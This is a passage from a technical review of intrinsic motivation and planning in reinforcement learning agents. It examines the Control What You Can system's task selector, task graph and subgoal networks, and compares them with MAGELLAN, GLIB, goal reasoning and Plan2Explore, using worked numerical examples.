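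For any steady success rate p, the two results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the apparent progress averages 0.2p(1 − p). The table applies this formula to the end of training, assuming that surprises have stopped and that the agent succeeds 98% of the time at mastered tasks and 1% of the time, by accident, with the random object. The last column includes the random picks.

| Part of the arena | Success rate | Average apparent progress | Share of rollouts |
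| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own position | 98% | 0.004 | 7% |
| Tool | 98% | 0.004 | 7% |
| Heavy object | 98% | 0.004 | 7% |
| 50% object | 50% | 0.050 | 75% |
| Random object | 1% | 0.002 | 4% |

Blaes and colleagues report the same outcome. When their agent could control everything controllable, it gave most of its attention to the 50% object, which they attribute to randomness in the success rate. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that the agent doesn't try disproportionately often to improve at tasks it can't fully solve.

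The noise is also much larger than the signal from real learning. If an agent's success rate rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 200 attempts, its true progress is 0.005 per attempt. At the halfway point, the selector measures about 0.05, nearly all of it from chance differences between successes and failures. So in practice the selector mostly favours tasks with middling success rates, much like the intermediate-difficulty methods that Colas and colleagues criticise. It probably works as well as it does because a half-learned skill is usually worth practising. It chooses badly only when the environment causes the failures.

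This does little harm in the arena, because by then the agent has nothing else to learn. In a larger world, it could slow learning a great deal. For example, with a hundred unreliable objects and one half-learned tool, the tool would get about 1% of the rollouts.

The mistake is to take the absolute value of each small change before averaging. Averaged first, the ups and downs of a coin flip cancel. A simple way to do this is to compare the mean of the last M attempts with the mean of the M attempts before them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use such a scheme as one of their baselines. The effect of the window length is easy to calculate for the agent that takes 200 attempts to learn a task:

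| Window length M | Real improvement between windows | Average difference due to chance at a 50% success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 attempts | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 100 attempts | 0.50 | 0.06 |

With windows of ten attempts, chance produces differences more than three times as large as the real improvement. With windows of a hundred, the real improvement is about nine times as large as the noise. However, the agent then needs 200 attempts at a task before it has a full comparison, and it might have mastered an easy task in 20.

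A statistical test could help by treating a change in success rate as zero unless it is too large to be explained by chance. For two windows of 100 attempts each, with a success rate near one half, the usual 5% standard requires a difference of about 0.14. The object that the agent is really learning to control passes this test easily. The object whose success rate stays at 50% would still pass by chance about one time in twenty, so an agent that repeated the test after every rollout would get frequent false alarms.

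Some adjustments make the problem worse. Colas and colleagues describe a selector that multiplies progress by the failure rate to favour skills the agent has not yet mastered. With the figures for the end of training, this would raise the 50% object's share, before random picks, from 78% to 92%.

### From regions of space to goals in words

The arena has five tasks, so the selector can keep a separate record for each. A robot arm that can reach for any point on a table, however, has infinitely many goals and will rarely attempt the same one twice. According to Colas and colleagues, Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) handled this by estimating progress over regions of the goal space and choosing goals more often from those where absolute progress was high. The agent learned the region boundaries itself, which is feasible when a goal consists of a few coordinates.

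Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning. They grouped goals into modules by kind and trained a single policy to pursue all of them, whereas Blaes and colleagues train a separate policy for each task. The agent chose which module to practise based on its absolute progress in each. It worked through goals of increasing complexity, went back to those it was forgetting, and coped with distracting goals and with changes to its own body.

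Goals expressed in language are harder to divide up. An agent with ten thousand sentences as goals cannot keep ten recent attempts at each. It could regularly test itself on all of them, but ten attempts at each would take 100,000 rollouts per test. It could update each goal's record only when it attempts that goal, but then it would miss transfer, in which practice at one goal improves performance at another. Transfer also occurs in the arena, where learning to drive makes the tool task easier, but with only five tasks the agent soon detects it through occasional random picks. An expert could sort the goals into groups in advance, but Gaven and colleagues consider such groupings brittle because they do not account for transfer between groups and can hide differences within them.

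Their system, MAGELLAN, predicts competence instead of counting successes. The agent is a large language model that acts in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where goals and observations are sentences. A second version of the same model reads a goal, and a small network attached to it outputs the probability that the agent will achieve it. The system trains this predictor on the outcomes of recent attempts and stores its earlier versions. Learning progress for goal g is then

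ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C_now is the current predictor and C_earlier is the stored version from N updates before. The agent draws goals in proportion to this number, apart from a share of random picks that shrinks from 100% to 20% over training.

The language model represents similar sentences in similar ways, so results on one goal also change the predictions for similar goals. If the agent learned to grow a carrot, its predicted competence at growing a potato would rise before it had tried. This depends on training the language model further. When Gaven and colleagues froze the language model inside the predictor, results were poor, which suggests that the agent has to learn which goals are alike for its own purposes rather than rely on general similarity of meaning.

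MAGELLAN was the only method that let the agent master all of a large, changing set of goals. It also estimated progress about as well as a method that used expert-defined groups, and it predicted competence on goals the agent had never attempted. It should also be less affected by unreliable objects, although this is an inference from the design. If a goal succeeds half the time, the earlier and current predictors should both estimate its success rate at about 50%, so the difference between their estimates should be small.

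### Experiments that compare the motives

Three recent studies compare several intrinsic motives directly. Mantiuk and colleagues tested simulated agents on small grids. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied people and agents playing Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which players gather materials and build tools. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards on agents that learn with a world model.

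| Study | Learners | Environment | What counted as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mantiuk and colleagues | Agents seeking novelty, information gain, empowerment, or a mixture of the last two | Grids with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice | New states found, deaths, performance on later tasks |
| Lidayan and colleagues | 24 adults, 26 children, and four types of agent with 13 training runs for each type that learned | Crafter, up to 20 minutes per person and a million steps per trained agent | Achievements unlocked, share of the map visited |
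| Keller and colleagues | Agents with 9 curiosity, 4 entropy and 11 competency rewards | Simulated robots and Craftax, a reimplementation of Crafter | Performance on later tasks |

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's model of the world. Entropy here measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits across states, so it is similar to novelty.

The studies disagree most about empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues found that people with higher empowerment or higher entropy unlocked more achievements. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily, so they suggest that agents should seek variety early and control later. Keller and colleagues found that competency rewards, which include four versions of empowerment, were the weakest family overall. They ranked all 24 rewards in six settings on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the ranks of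 each family's four best. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. The entropy family has only four rewards, so its average includes even the weakest. Competency rewards did especially badly when the agent had to learn from images, as in Craftax.

The way Lidayan and colleagues measured empowerment resolves much of this conflict. They added it up over all the states a player had experienced, and situations the player hadn't tried contributed little. A player who explores widely and learns what each tool does will therefore end up with a high total, whatever their goal. None of the agents used empowerment as a reward. The result shows that good explorers gain control, but pursuing control could still be a poor way to explore.

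In the simplest simulation by Mantiuk and colleagues, with 10,000 steps per run, the agent that sought only empowerment stayed in its starting state. It could go forward, turn left or turn right. On any reliable tile, these actions lead to three different states, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of empowerment, so no other tile could be better than the first. Untried tiles even looked worse, because in the agent's initial model every action could lead anywhere. A more advanced agent that learned from images explored its first room but never left it. But in environments where walls or balls moved at random, empowerment prepared agents for later tasks better than novelty or information gain did, because they had to keep moving to keep control.

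Studies also disagree about information gain. On the simple grid, it led to the most thorough exploration but also to frequent deaths, because the agent kept returning to the ice to predict it better and slid into the lava. In Crafter, it was not consistently related to people's achievements. Keller and colleagues, however, found curiosity rewards to be the best, and several of these estimate information gain.

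The definitions explain part of this. Lidayan and colleagues calculated information gain from how often a player had tried each action in each state, so pressing every button everywhere scored well even though most buttons did nothing. For their image-based agent, Mantiuk and colleagues compared the model's belief before and after each observation. Measured this way, every toss of a fair coin yields 1 bit, even if the model already gives each side a probability of one half. The reward therefore has the same weakness as prediction error, and the agent became fixated on randomly moving walls. Keller and colleagues did not design their tests around a noisy television, so their results are not evidence that curiosity would cope with one.

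The family of rewards that Keller and colleagues call curiosity is also broader than its name suggests. It includes Never Give Up, the best reward in Craftax, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. An agent pretrained with it scored 15.8 after 500,000 further steps with the game's own reward, against 5.9 for an agent without pretraining. The agent without pretraining would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. However, pretraining itself took 5 million steps, so the method saves experience only if unrewarded practice needs few resources or serves many later tasks.

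Agents that combined motives did well in more than one of these experiments. On the simple grid, an agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the environment and avoided the ice once it had learned that the ice was uncontrollable. It made more discoveries per death than agents with a single motive. The advantage was smaller for the image-based agents.

None of the three studies tested learning progress as Blaes and colleagues define it, where an agent sets itself a goal and tracks its success rate. The most similar of the 24 rewards track a fall in prediction error or a rise in estimated empowerment. The competency family's poor results are therefore weak evidence about agents that practise towards explicit goals. Lidayan and colleagues did find tentative evidence in favour of goals in what players said to themselves. Among ten children, the share of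 remarks that stated a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff", correlated at 0.8 with the average number of achievements per game. The sample is tiny, the analysis was exploratory, and children who play well may just have more goals to announce.

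## How Control What You Can learns to plan

Once the task selector has picked the heavy object for a rollout, the agent needs a plan for moving it that specifies the order of the tasks and where each preparatory task should stop. Blaes and colleagues treat these as separate learning problems. A table called the task graph ranks the possible orders, and a set of small networks proposes the stopping points. The agent learns both from the rollouts in which it practises driving and carrying.

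### The task graph

The task graph has a row for each task and a column for everything that could come immediately before it, which means any other task or the start of the rollout. For task i and predecessor j, the agent calculates

Qᵢⱼ = average of [ 1 − Tᵢⱼ / T_max + 0.001 × (1 if a surprise occurred in goal space i, otherwise 0) ]

Bᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼ / Σₖ Qᵢₖ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the number of steps that task i took when it came right after task j, and T_max is the time limit, 1,600 steps in the arena. If task i failed, Tᵢⱼ counts as 1,600, so only the surprise bonus can contribute. The average covers a window of 100 attempts, and the second formula rescales each row to add up to 1.

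Suppose the agent takes 400 steps to move the tool to its target after locomotion (moving itself), and 1,200 when it begins the tool task from the start. These step counts, and those in the plan below, are invented. The scores are 1 − 400/1,600 = 0.75 and 1 − 1,200/1,600 = 0.25. If no other predecessor has ever worked, the row already adds up to 1, and locomotion is three times as likely as "start" to come before the tool task.

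The score combines speed with reliability. A pair of tasks that always succeeds in 1,000 steps scores 0.375, and so does a pair that succeeds in 400 steps half the time. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Blaes and colleagues point out that the score also depends on how well the policy for task i works and how well the agent chose the stopping point of task j. The right order of tasks can therefore score badly at first because the agent drove to the wrong place.

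The surprise bonus matters only until the first successes. One success in 100 attempts, at 1,200 steps, adds 0.0025 to the average, more than the 0.001 added by a surprise in all 100. Before any success, however, rescaling the row magnifies small differences in surprise. If the tool moved unexpectedly in five of 100 attempts after locomotion and in one of 100 from the start, the raw scores would be 0.00005 and 0.00001, and the planner would favour locomotion by five to one.

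### Planning backwards

The planner starts from the selected task and uses that task's row to pick a predecessor. It then uses the predecessor's row to pick the task before that, and so on until it picks "start". No task may appear twice in the chain. Researchers in classical AI planning call this method goal regression. The agent then carries out the chain in forward order.

An agent that has learned to move the heavy object could have the following scores. Every unlisted pair has always failed, and the table leaves out the surprise bonus.

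| Task | What came just before | Steps taken | Score | Share of the row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy object | Tool | 800 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Tool | Locomotion | 400 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Tool | Start | 1,200 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Locomotion | Start | 320 | 0.80 | 100% |

The planner works backward from the heavy object, picking the tool, then probably locomotion, then "start". In forward order, this plan takes 320 + 400 + 800 = 1,520 steps. Without locomotion, the plan needs 1,200 + 800 = 2,000 steps and runs out of time.

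How often the planner makes this mistake depends on how it selects entries, which the paper leaves unclear. Blaes and colleagues call the selection rule ε-greedy, with ε at 0.05, which would normally mean taking the highest entry except in one choice out of twenty. Locomotion would then come before the tool about 96% of the time. But they also describe the entries as selection probabilities, which would put the figure near 72%.

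The agent has a world model but uses it only to detect surprises, so the planner doesn't simulate any of these plans. In a blog post about the system, Blaes and colleagues describe the task planner as a contextual bandit: given the task that comes next, it chooses which task to do before it. It makes each choice separately and never compares the total time of two complete plans. When the alternative plan runs out of time, the failure also lowers the score for doing the tool task before the heavy object, even though that ordering was correct. This does no harm here, because no other predecessor of the heavy object works.

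The agent also can't revise a plan halfway through. It moves on to the next task only when it reaches the current subgoal, so a chain that begins with an impossible task usually wastes the whole rollout. Bad chains are common early on, when every predecessor is equally likely. The correct chain for the heavy object then has a probability of 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3, or one in 60. Over thousands of rollouts, the agent would still pick this chain quite often, but it is much less likely to stop in the right places by chance.

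### Subgoal networks

A random driving target lies within one unit of the tool about 0.8% of the time, and a random target for the tool lies that close to the heavy object equally rarely. If both have to be right, along with the order, the chance is about one in a million rollouts. The agent gets only about ten thousand. (This ignores lucky collisions on the way.)

Blaes and colleagues therefore train a small network for each pair of tasks. For the step from task j to task i, it scores any state s by how good a place it would be to stop task j and begin task i:

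G(s) = exp[ −γ Σ ( w¹ₖₗ sₖ + w²ₖₗ sₗ + w³ₖₗ )² ]

The sum covers all pairs (k, l) of numbers in the state, and the agent learns three weights for each pair and the overall sharpness γ. For the step from locomotion to the tool, sₖ could be the agent's x-coordinate and sₗ the tool's. With weights of 1, −1 and 0, the term becomes the squared difference between the two. If the network learns the same weights for the y-coordinates and ignores all other pairs, then G = exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the agent and the tool. With γ at 1, G is 1 when they coincide, 0.37 at a distance of one unit and 0.02 at two units. If w³ were −2 for the x-coordinates, G would instead be highest when the agent is two units to the right of the tool.

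To get a subgoal, the agent looks for the state with the highest score, but holds fixed the coordinates of every task still to come in the chain. Without this rule, the network could satisfy "agent and tool in the same place" by asking for the tool to come to the agent, which the driving policy can't arrange. Suppose the agent is at (2, 3), the tool at (8, 5), the heavy object at (15, 12) and the final target at (4, 16). The plan then runs as follows:

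1. During locomotion, the tool and the heavy object are fixed, so the best state has the agent at (8, 5). This is the subgoal for the driving policy.
2. During the tool task, only the heavy object is fixed. The best state has the agent, the tool and the heavy object all at (15, 12), so the tool policy aims for that point.
3. During the final task, the agent uses the target that the environment drew, (4, 16).

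The agent recalculates the subgoal every five steps. The form of G lets it calculate the best point directly with a formula, so it does not need to search all possible subgoals, which a reviewer worried would be impractical in large state spaces.

However, a network of this form can represent only simple positional relations. For example, if the agent can push a crate from the left or from the right but not from on top, any G of this form that scores both sides highly must also give a high score to the point midway between them, where the crate is. Fixed weights also can't exactly express the right offset from the centre of a tool with a handle that turns, because that offset changes with the tool's angle.

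### How a collision teaches the agent where to go

The networks learn from states labeled 1 or 0. A state during task j gets the label 1 if the agent switched from it to task i and then succeeded at task i, or if a surprise occurred there in task i's goal space. Other states get 0.

Early in training, the agent has no successes with the tool, so its first positive examples have to come from surprises. Suppose it is practising driving and hits the tool at step 700. The collision causes a surprise, so the state at step 700 gets the label 1 and the 699 states before it get 0. The agent discards the states after the collision because it can't tell which label they should have. Labelling them 0 would be harmful in the arena, because the tool travels with the agent after pick-up, and hundreds of states with the two in the same place would count as negative examples.

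After one collision at (8, 5), either the tool or the spot on the floor could be the explanation. A second collision at (13, 2), in a rollout with a different arrangement, rules out the spot. Blaes and colleagues found that about ten examples were enough for a network to learn a relation. They attribute this to the network's simple form. With 16 numbers in the state, each network has only 361 adjustable parameters. They also rebalance each training batch so that the zeros don't outweigh the rare positive examples.

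Collisions become more frequent once the agent can drive. If contact happens within one unit on either side, a drive of ten units sweeps about 20 square units, or 5% of the floor. At that rate, 200 drives would produce ten collisions. The real contact distance may be different, but the estimate shows how a competent driver could collect enough examples by accident fairly quickly.

The low-level policy for the tool then gets useful experience for the first time. Its reward at each step is minus the squared distance between the tool and its target. While the agent is away from the tool, this reward stays the same whatever the agent does, so the policy has nothing to learn from. When the subgoal network directs the agent to the tool, the tool policy takes over in a state where its actions can affect the reward. The resulting successes raise the score of locomotion in the task graph and give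 the subgoal network more positive examples.

The same process then repeats with the heavy object. An agent that can carry the tool will eventually bring it to the heavy object, which then moves unexpectedly. The network for this step learns that the agent, the tool and the heavy object must all be in the same place.

### Results in the arena

Blaes and colleagues ran the system with ten random seeds. At first the agent divided its rollouts evenly among the five tasks, but it soon spent most of them on locomotion. Once it could drive, it turned to the tool and the 50% object. It learned to control the heavy object at about 3.5 million steps, or at least 2,200 rollouts. By 10 million steps it could control everything controllable, for an average competence of 70%, the maximum possible in this arena.

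As expected, the learned task graph put locomotion first, then the tool, then the heavy object. Blaes and colleagues also tested the heavy object on a fine grid of target points, with 20 random starting arrangements for each point, because an average success rate can hide parts of the floor that the agent never reaches. The reachable area grew from zero to almost the whole arena.

They compared the agent with four others:

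- SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained on each task separately. Their own agent uses SAC for its low-level policies in the arena.
- HIRO, a hierarchical method in which an upper policy sets goals for a lower one.
- ICM-E, a curiosity method that adds prediction error to the reward.
- ICM-S, a version that adds the surprise signal instead.

All four learned locomotion and nothing else, which puts their average competence at about 20%. The ICM-S result is the most informative because ICM-S uses the same surprise signal as the full system. Reviewers had asked for curiosity baselines. In their reply, which NeurIPS published, Blaes and colleagues say they tried a range of weights for the intrinsic reward without success. Rewarding an agent for surprises apparently isn't enough in an arena this large. The full system also uses surprises to record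 where the agent should go next time.

The full system nevertheless had an advantage in the comparison. The baselines divided their practice equally among the tasks and learned each one from scratch, so learning to drive in the locomotion task didn't help them with the tool. HIRO had to work this way because it doesn't support several tasks at once. One reviewer, in the reports that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, found the results "quite impressive" but noted that no baseline used all the structure available to the new system.

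To help SAC and HIRO, Blaes and colleagues added the distance between the agent and the tool to the reward. Both eventually learned to control the tool, though much more slowly than the full system, and neither learned to control the heavy object. The blog post says that other methods could solve the tasks when the reward was well shaped, but in the arena this was true of the tool and not the heavy object.

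### Results with a robot arm

The second test used a simulated robot arm with a gripper, a hook and a box that the gripper can't reach. The arm has to pull the box closer with the hook. The three tasks are moving the gripper, moving the hook and moving the box. The state contains 40 numbers, and a rollout lasts at most 150 steps.

Finding the right subgoal is harder here than in the arena, because the hook has an awkward shape. If the gripper touches it in the wrong place, the hook moves but the arm can't lift it. This touch can still be surprising, so the subgoal network would learn from it as a positive example.

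In other respects the test is easier. The objects are close together, so the arm often moves them by accident. The box always starts near the upper end of the hook, and the robot always has to pull it only a short way towards itself to reach the target.

| Method | Arena | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control What You Can | Everything controllable | All three tasks, almost perfectly |
| DDPG+HER | Not among the baselines | All three tasks, almost perfectly, but more slowly |
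| SAC, HIRO, ICM-S, ICM-E | Locomotion only | Moving the gripper only, and slowly |

DDPG+HER combines a standard algorithm for continuous movements with hindsight learning, which relabels failed attempts. It learned to use the hook without a task graph or subgoal networks. Blaes and colleagues used the same algorithm for their low-level policies in this test, so the two systems differ mainly in how tasks are selected and planned. Control What You Can learned the hook and box tasks faster but performed no better in the end.

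This makes the missing table entry for DDPG+HER in the arena important. Hindsight learning needs the object to move now and then. If a rollout leaves the tool where it was, relabelling it teaches the agent only that doing nothing keeps the tool in place. Most rollouts in the arena would be like this, so DDPG+HER would probably have struggled there too, but without the experiment this is only a guess. The evidence that planning makes the difference between success and failure therefore comes from one environment, where the comparison left out DDPG+HER, the strongest competitor in the other environment.

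### Removing parts of the system

Blaes and colleagues also trained versions of their agent with one component missing. Without surprise, the agent did no better than SAC and learned only locomotion. The subgoal networks received too few positive examples and kept proposing random subgoals, so the agent never made the successful switches that would have provided more examples. It didn't learn a meaningful task graph either.

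The task selector, the task graph and the subgoal networks all use surprise, and this experiment removed it from all three at once. The shortage of positive examples suggests that this affected the subgoal networks most. A cleaner test would remove surprise from one component at a time.

When a uniform choice among the five tasks replaced the task selector, the agent still learned but needed more rollouts to master the hard tasks. One would expect this if the selector's measure of progress is mostly noise. One of the NeurIPS reviewers argued that the method's strength lies in its architecture and not in any particular intrinsic motivation. The ablations support this for learning progress but not for surprise, because the architecture doesn't work without surprise.

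### Built-in knowledge

Blaes and colleagues say that the agent's only prior knowledge comes from the goal spaces, which specify which coordinates belong together. But the agent also perceives the whole state at all times, so it never has to search for a tool that is out of sight.

A NeurIPS reviewer also counted the distance measure for each goal space, the procedure for drawing goals and the tuning of a system with eight components as supervision. The procedure for drawing goals helps the agent because the environment only draws possible targets. An agent that set its own targets might spend many rollouts trying to put the box inside a wall. In their blog post, Blaes and colleagues leave open how an agent could learn which goals are feasible.

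Several settings also changed between the workshop version and the conference paper. The weight on surprise in the task graph fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the weight in the task selector rose from 0.01 to 0.1, and the window for measuring competence shrank from 50 attempts to 10. The ablations don't vary these numbers, so it is hard to say how much the results depend on them. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could reproduce the experiments without the code, which Blaes and colleagues later made public. No independent replication appears to have been published.

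### Limits of the task graph

Another reviewer pointed out that the task graph doesn't depend on the particular goal. Suppose the agent needs one tool to move a heavy object to the left and another to move it to the right, with half the targets on each side. If the correct tool succeeds in 800 steps, each tool scores 0.5 on half the attempts and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.25. Because the averages are equal, the planner brings the wrong tool half the time, however long it trains.

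The rule against repeating a task causes a similar problem. An agent that has to drive to a key, carry it to a door and then drive on to a crate would need the locomotion task twice in one chain. The policy for a later task might learn to include the second drive, but it would have to do so from scratch, which the planner is supposed to avoid. Neither problem arose in the experiments, where the dependencies form a single short chain. The reviewers suggested harder task graphs as a next step. *Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a project page of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where the system was developed, lists a more flexible planning structure as a direction for further work.

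Success at one task can also undo another. Blaes and colleagues test one goal at a time, so the agent never has to leave the heavy object in one corner and the tool in another. *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang, 2021) addresses this problem. (Martius also co-wrote *Control What You Can*.) A simulated robot arm has to arrange several pucks on a table, and in the harder version springs join some of the pucks. The agent first learns which objects affect which others. It is then penalized for disturbing objects that it doesn't need for the current subgoal, and it leaves its own position until last, since moving the arm into place early would be pointless. The results were clearly worse without the penalty, and they were also worse when the subgoals were in random order.

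In the arena, the same reasoning would put the heavy object first, then the tool, then the agent. This is the reverse of the order in which the agent learns to control them. The task graph can't supply the reversed order because it records only which tasks make others possible, not which tasks spoil the results of others.

Another criticism is about how the agent values practice at a prerequisite. Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Tasks with Non-Stationary Interdependencies*, group *Control What You Can* with systems that choose tasks by a bandit, which credits each task only with its own progress. They argue that when tasks depend on one another, a prerequisite should also get credit for the progress it makes possible later. An earlier system, described in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (2019), does this by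 passing the motivation for a hard task back to its prerequisites. A comparison system without this feature lost its motivation for the easy tasks once it had mastered them, and then wasted trials on hard tasks whose preconditions weren't met.

The objection applies only partly to *Control What You Can*. Its selector does come to choose locomotion less often, but when it picks the heavy object, the planner adds locomotion and the tool to the same rollout, so the agent practises both without selecting either as its goal. The objection is stronger when a prerequisite is only half-learned and its success rate has stalled, because the selector then gives it no extra weight for being useful.

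In Romero and colleagues' experiment, a Baxter robot had to press six buttons, some of which lit up only after others. The bandit system needed about 300 rounds of training to reach 90% performance and was clearly slower than the system that passed motivation back. The experiment didn't test *Control What You Can* itself, which chains short skills together, whereas each of the bandit system's skills had to cover the whole sequence of buttons.

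Romero and colleagues' newest system, H-GRAIL, is built much like *Control What You Can*, with a bandit that picks the final task and a second layer that learns the sequence leading up to it. Halfway through a run of 2,000 rounds, they changed which buttons depended on which. Performance fell, the drop renewed the robot's intrinsic motivation to practise the affected tasks, and it learned the new sequences. The workshop version of *Control What You Can* assumes that dependencies stay fixed. It should also be able to adapt, because it makes occasional random choices and its running averages cover only the last 100 attempts, but Blaes and colleagues did not test this by changing the dependencies.

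## Other ways to combine intrinsic motivation with planning

Blaes and colleagues use intrinsic motivation to pick a task to practise, and a learned table, the task graph, to decide what should come before it. Other designs use intrinsic motivation in one of three ways. It can set a goal that an ordinary planner then tries to reach. It can be the quantity that the planner maximises. Or it can drive an agent to collect skills, which a separate procedure later turns into terms that a planner can use. The choice affects how much computation planning takes, how much harm a wrong model does, and whether the agent can later work on a goal that a user gives it.

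### Novel goals for an ordinary planner

A classical planner works with facts that are either true or false, such as "the robot is holding the blue block". It also needs operators, which are rules that state what must be true before an action works (the precondition) and what the action changes (the effect). Experts usually write these rules by hand. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020), in *GLIB*, give their agent the list of possible facts and actions, but it has to learn the rules by experiment. The name stands for goal-literal babbling: a literal is a single fact, and the agent "babbles" goals much as an infant babbles sounds. It works as follows:

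1. The agent draws a random goal from short combinations of facts that it has never seen together, such as "be at a place where there is a key". It also draws an action to try when it gets there, such as picking up the key.
2. A standard planner looks for a way to reach the goal, using the rules learned so far.
3. If the planner finds one, the agent carries out the plan and then tries the extra action. If 100 draws produce no plan, it takes one random action instead.
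4. The agent records what happened and relearns the rules if the result contradicts them.

In a test called Keys and Doors, a robot on a grid needs keys to enter locked rooms. Under its initial rules, no action changes anything, so every goal looks impossible and it moves at random. It wrongly concludes from one successful move that it can move anywhere. It then plans a trip to a key and picks it up. Later it plans to walk into a locked room, fails, and corrects the rule about moving.

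When an agent plans with wrong rules, errors accumulate over a long plan and can make the plan fail. Chitnis and colleagues point out that such a failure is ideal for an agent whose purpose is to learn, because it exposes a mistake in the rules. Wrong rules are harmful when they make a reachable goal look impossible, because the agent then never tries to reach it. The random action in step 3 is meant to get the agent out of such dead ends.

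They also prove that the learned rules converge on the true ones, given suitable assumptions about the learner, the planner and the environment. However, the proof gives little evidence about the value of setting goals, because it shows that the agent eventually runs out of novel goals and then acts at random forever, in an environment where random actions eventually reach everything.

The case for GLIB therefore rests on experiments in six domains, including block stacking, a simulated robot arm, and a road network where tyres can go flat. The test problems had goals of at least three facts, more than any goal the agent could have set itself. GLIB beat five other exploration methods in every domain, and in some, such as Keys and Doors, it needed up to a hundred times less experience.

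Its goals can be general ("hold some key") or specific ("hold the green key"). General goals worked better in every domain except the road network, which has so few kinds of fact that the agent soon runs out of new general combinations.

The designer has to choose the facts and provide actions that already work at the level of "pick up" and "move to". For the robot arm, Chitnis and colleagues wrote a program by hand to convert raw positions into facts. Novelty is also a poor motive for learning motor skills, because a goal stops being novel once its facts have occurred together. In the arena of Blaes and colleagues, an agent that carried the tool to the heavy object once by luck would stop pursuing that goal.

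GLIB also performs poorly in larger worlds. Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning*, found that its performance fell sharply in Baking-Large, a simulated kitchen with up to 2,523 possible actions and about 1,600 facts. Baking two soufflés there can take more than 26 preparatory actions. GLIB usually gets its first example of any new effect from a random action, and random actions in this kitchen rarely do anything useful.

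According to Feng and colleagues, the agent needs one example of each effect, and then counterexamples that correct the preconditions. They tested this with an oracle, a program that knows the true rules. The oracle demonstrated each effect once and then sent the agent to situations where its learned preconditions were most wrong. With both kinds of help, the agent consistently learned rules good enough for the long recipes. In a simple ball-carrying domain, three demonstrated steps were enough by themselves.

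This is the strongest recent result for planners with self-set goals, but it needs a teacher who already has the answers. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't fully autonomous and suggest that a language model or a person could provide the demonstrations. Their result shows that a successor to GLIB should look for informative failures, not just novelty.

### Changing the goal while acting

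A GLIB agent pursues its goal until the plan ends or fails. Planning researchers had long been interested in agents that reconsider their goals partway through a plan, a topic they call goal reasoning. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), a collection of eleven workshop papers, defines it as the ability to reason about, formulate, select and manage one's goals.

Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe a simulated car that hits a patch of ice during a turn. An agent that sticks to its route responds to the skid by turning the wheel further, and crashes into the building on the corner. A second version compares its expectations with its observations. When they differ, it suspends the route and gives priority to its safety goals, so it steers in the direction of movement and brakes. It misses the turn but stops safely, then plans a new route. It also records ice as a hazard and drives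 around the next patch.

In *Control What You Can*, a surprise marks something to practise and a state worth returning to. The car instead treats a surprise as a reason to stop what it is doing, a response the arena agent lacks.

A survey by Vattam, Klenk and colleagues in the same collection sorts such agents by how they notice changes, form new goals, and choose among their goals. A simulated rover called MADBot creates a goal to recharge when its battery falls below 50%. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's terms, this motive is internal but not intrinsic. Dora the Explorer, a mobile robot, creates a goal to explore each room it detects, which is closer to curiosity.

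Methods for choosing among goals range from dropping the old goal whenever a new one appears to weighing benefits against costs. Suppose one goal is worth 10 and costs 4, and another is worth 6 and costs 8. Pursuing both yields 16 − 12 = 4, while pursuing only the first yields 10 − 4 = 6, so a planner that weighs costs pursues only the first.

In most of these systems, people write the rules that link situations to goals, and the goals serve an assigned mission. Aha and colleagues noted in 2013 that the field had no mature application. Its lasting contribution here is the idea that an agent should monitor whether its current goal still makes sense, which most curiosity-driven planners do not do.

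### Planning towards disagreement

An agent can also plan for the intrinsic reward itself. Ordinary curiosity methods compute this reward after the agent has seen something new, and therefore teach it to return to places that are no longer new. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, use a world model to estimate novelty in advance. Their agent, Plan2Explore, learns from camera images and heads for situations in which several copies of a predictor disagree:

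D(s, a) = Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here μₖ is copy k's prediction of what follows action a in state s, μ̄ is the average prediction, and K = 5 is the number of copies. Suppose the agent is about to drive into the tool, and the copies predict that the tool's x-coordinate will be 8.0, 8.2, 8.4, 8.6 and 8.8. The average is 8.4 and the disagreement is 0.40 / 4 = 0.10. After enough collisions, all five copies make nearly the same prediction and the reward disappears.

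Disagreement handles randomness better than prediction error does. For the random object on the simplified grid, the squared error stays at 1. But if each copy learned the average jump from its own sample of n jumps, the expected disagreement would be 1/n, or 0.01 after a hundred jumps. The noise still attracts the agent at first, but less and less as the copies see more jumps.

Exploration repeats four steps:

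1. The agent trains its world model on everything it has seen.
2. It trains the five predictors on the same data.
3. It trains an exploration policy on sequences that the world model imagines, with disagreement as the reward.
4. It runs this policy in the environment and stores the new images.

A user then provides a reward function for a task. The agent scores its stored experience with this function and trains a new policy entirely in imagination. The planning takes place during training, since the finished policy only maps situations to actions.

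Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated movement tasks after 3.5 million steps. They compared it with Dreamer, an agent of similar design that received the task rewards throughout.

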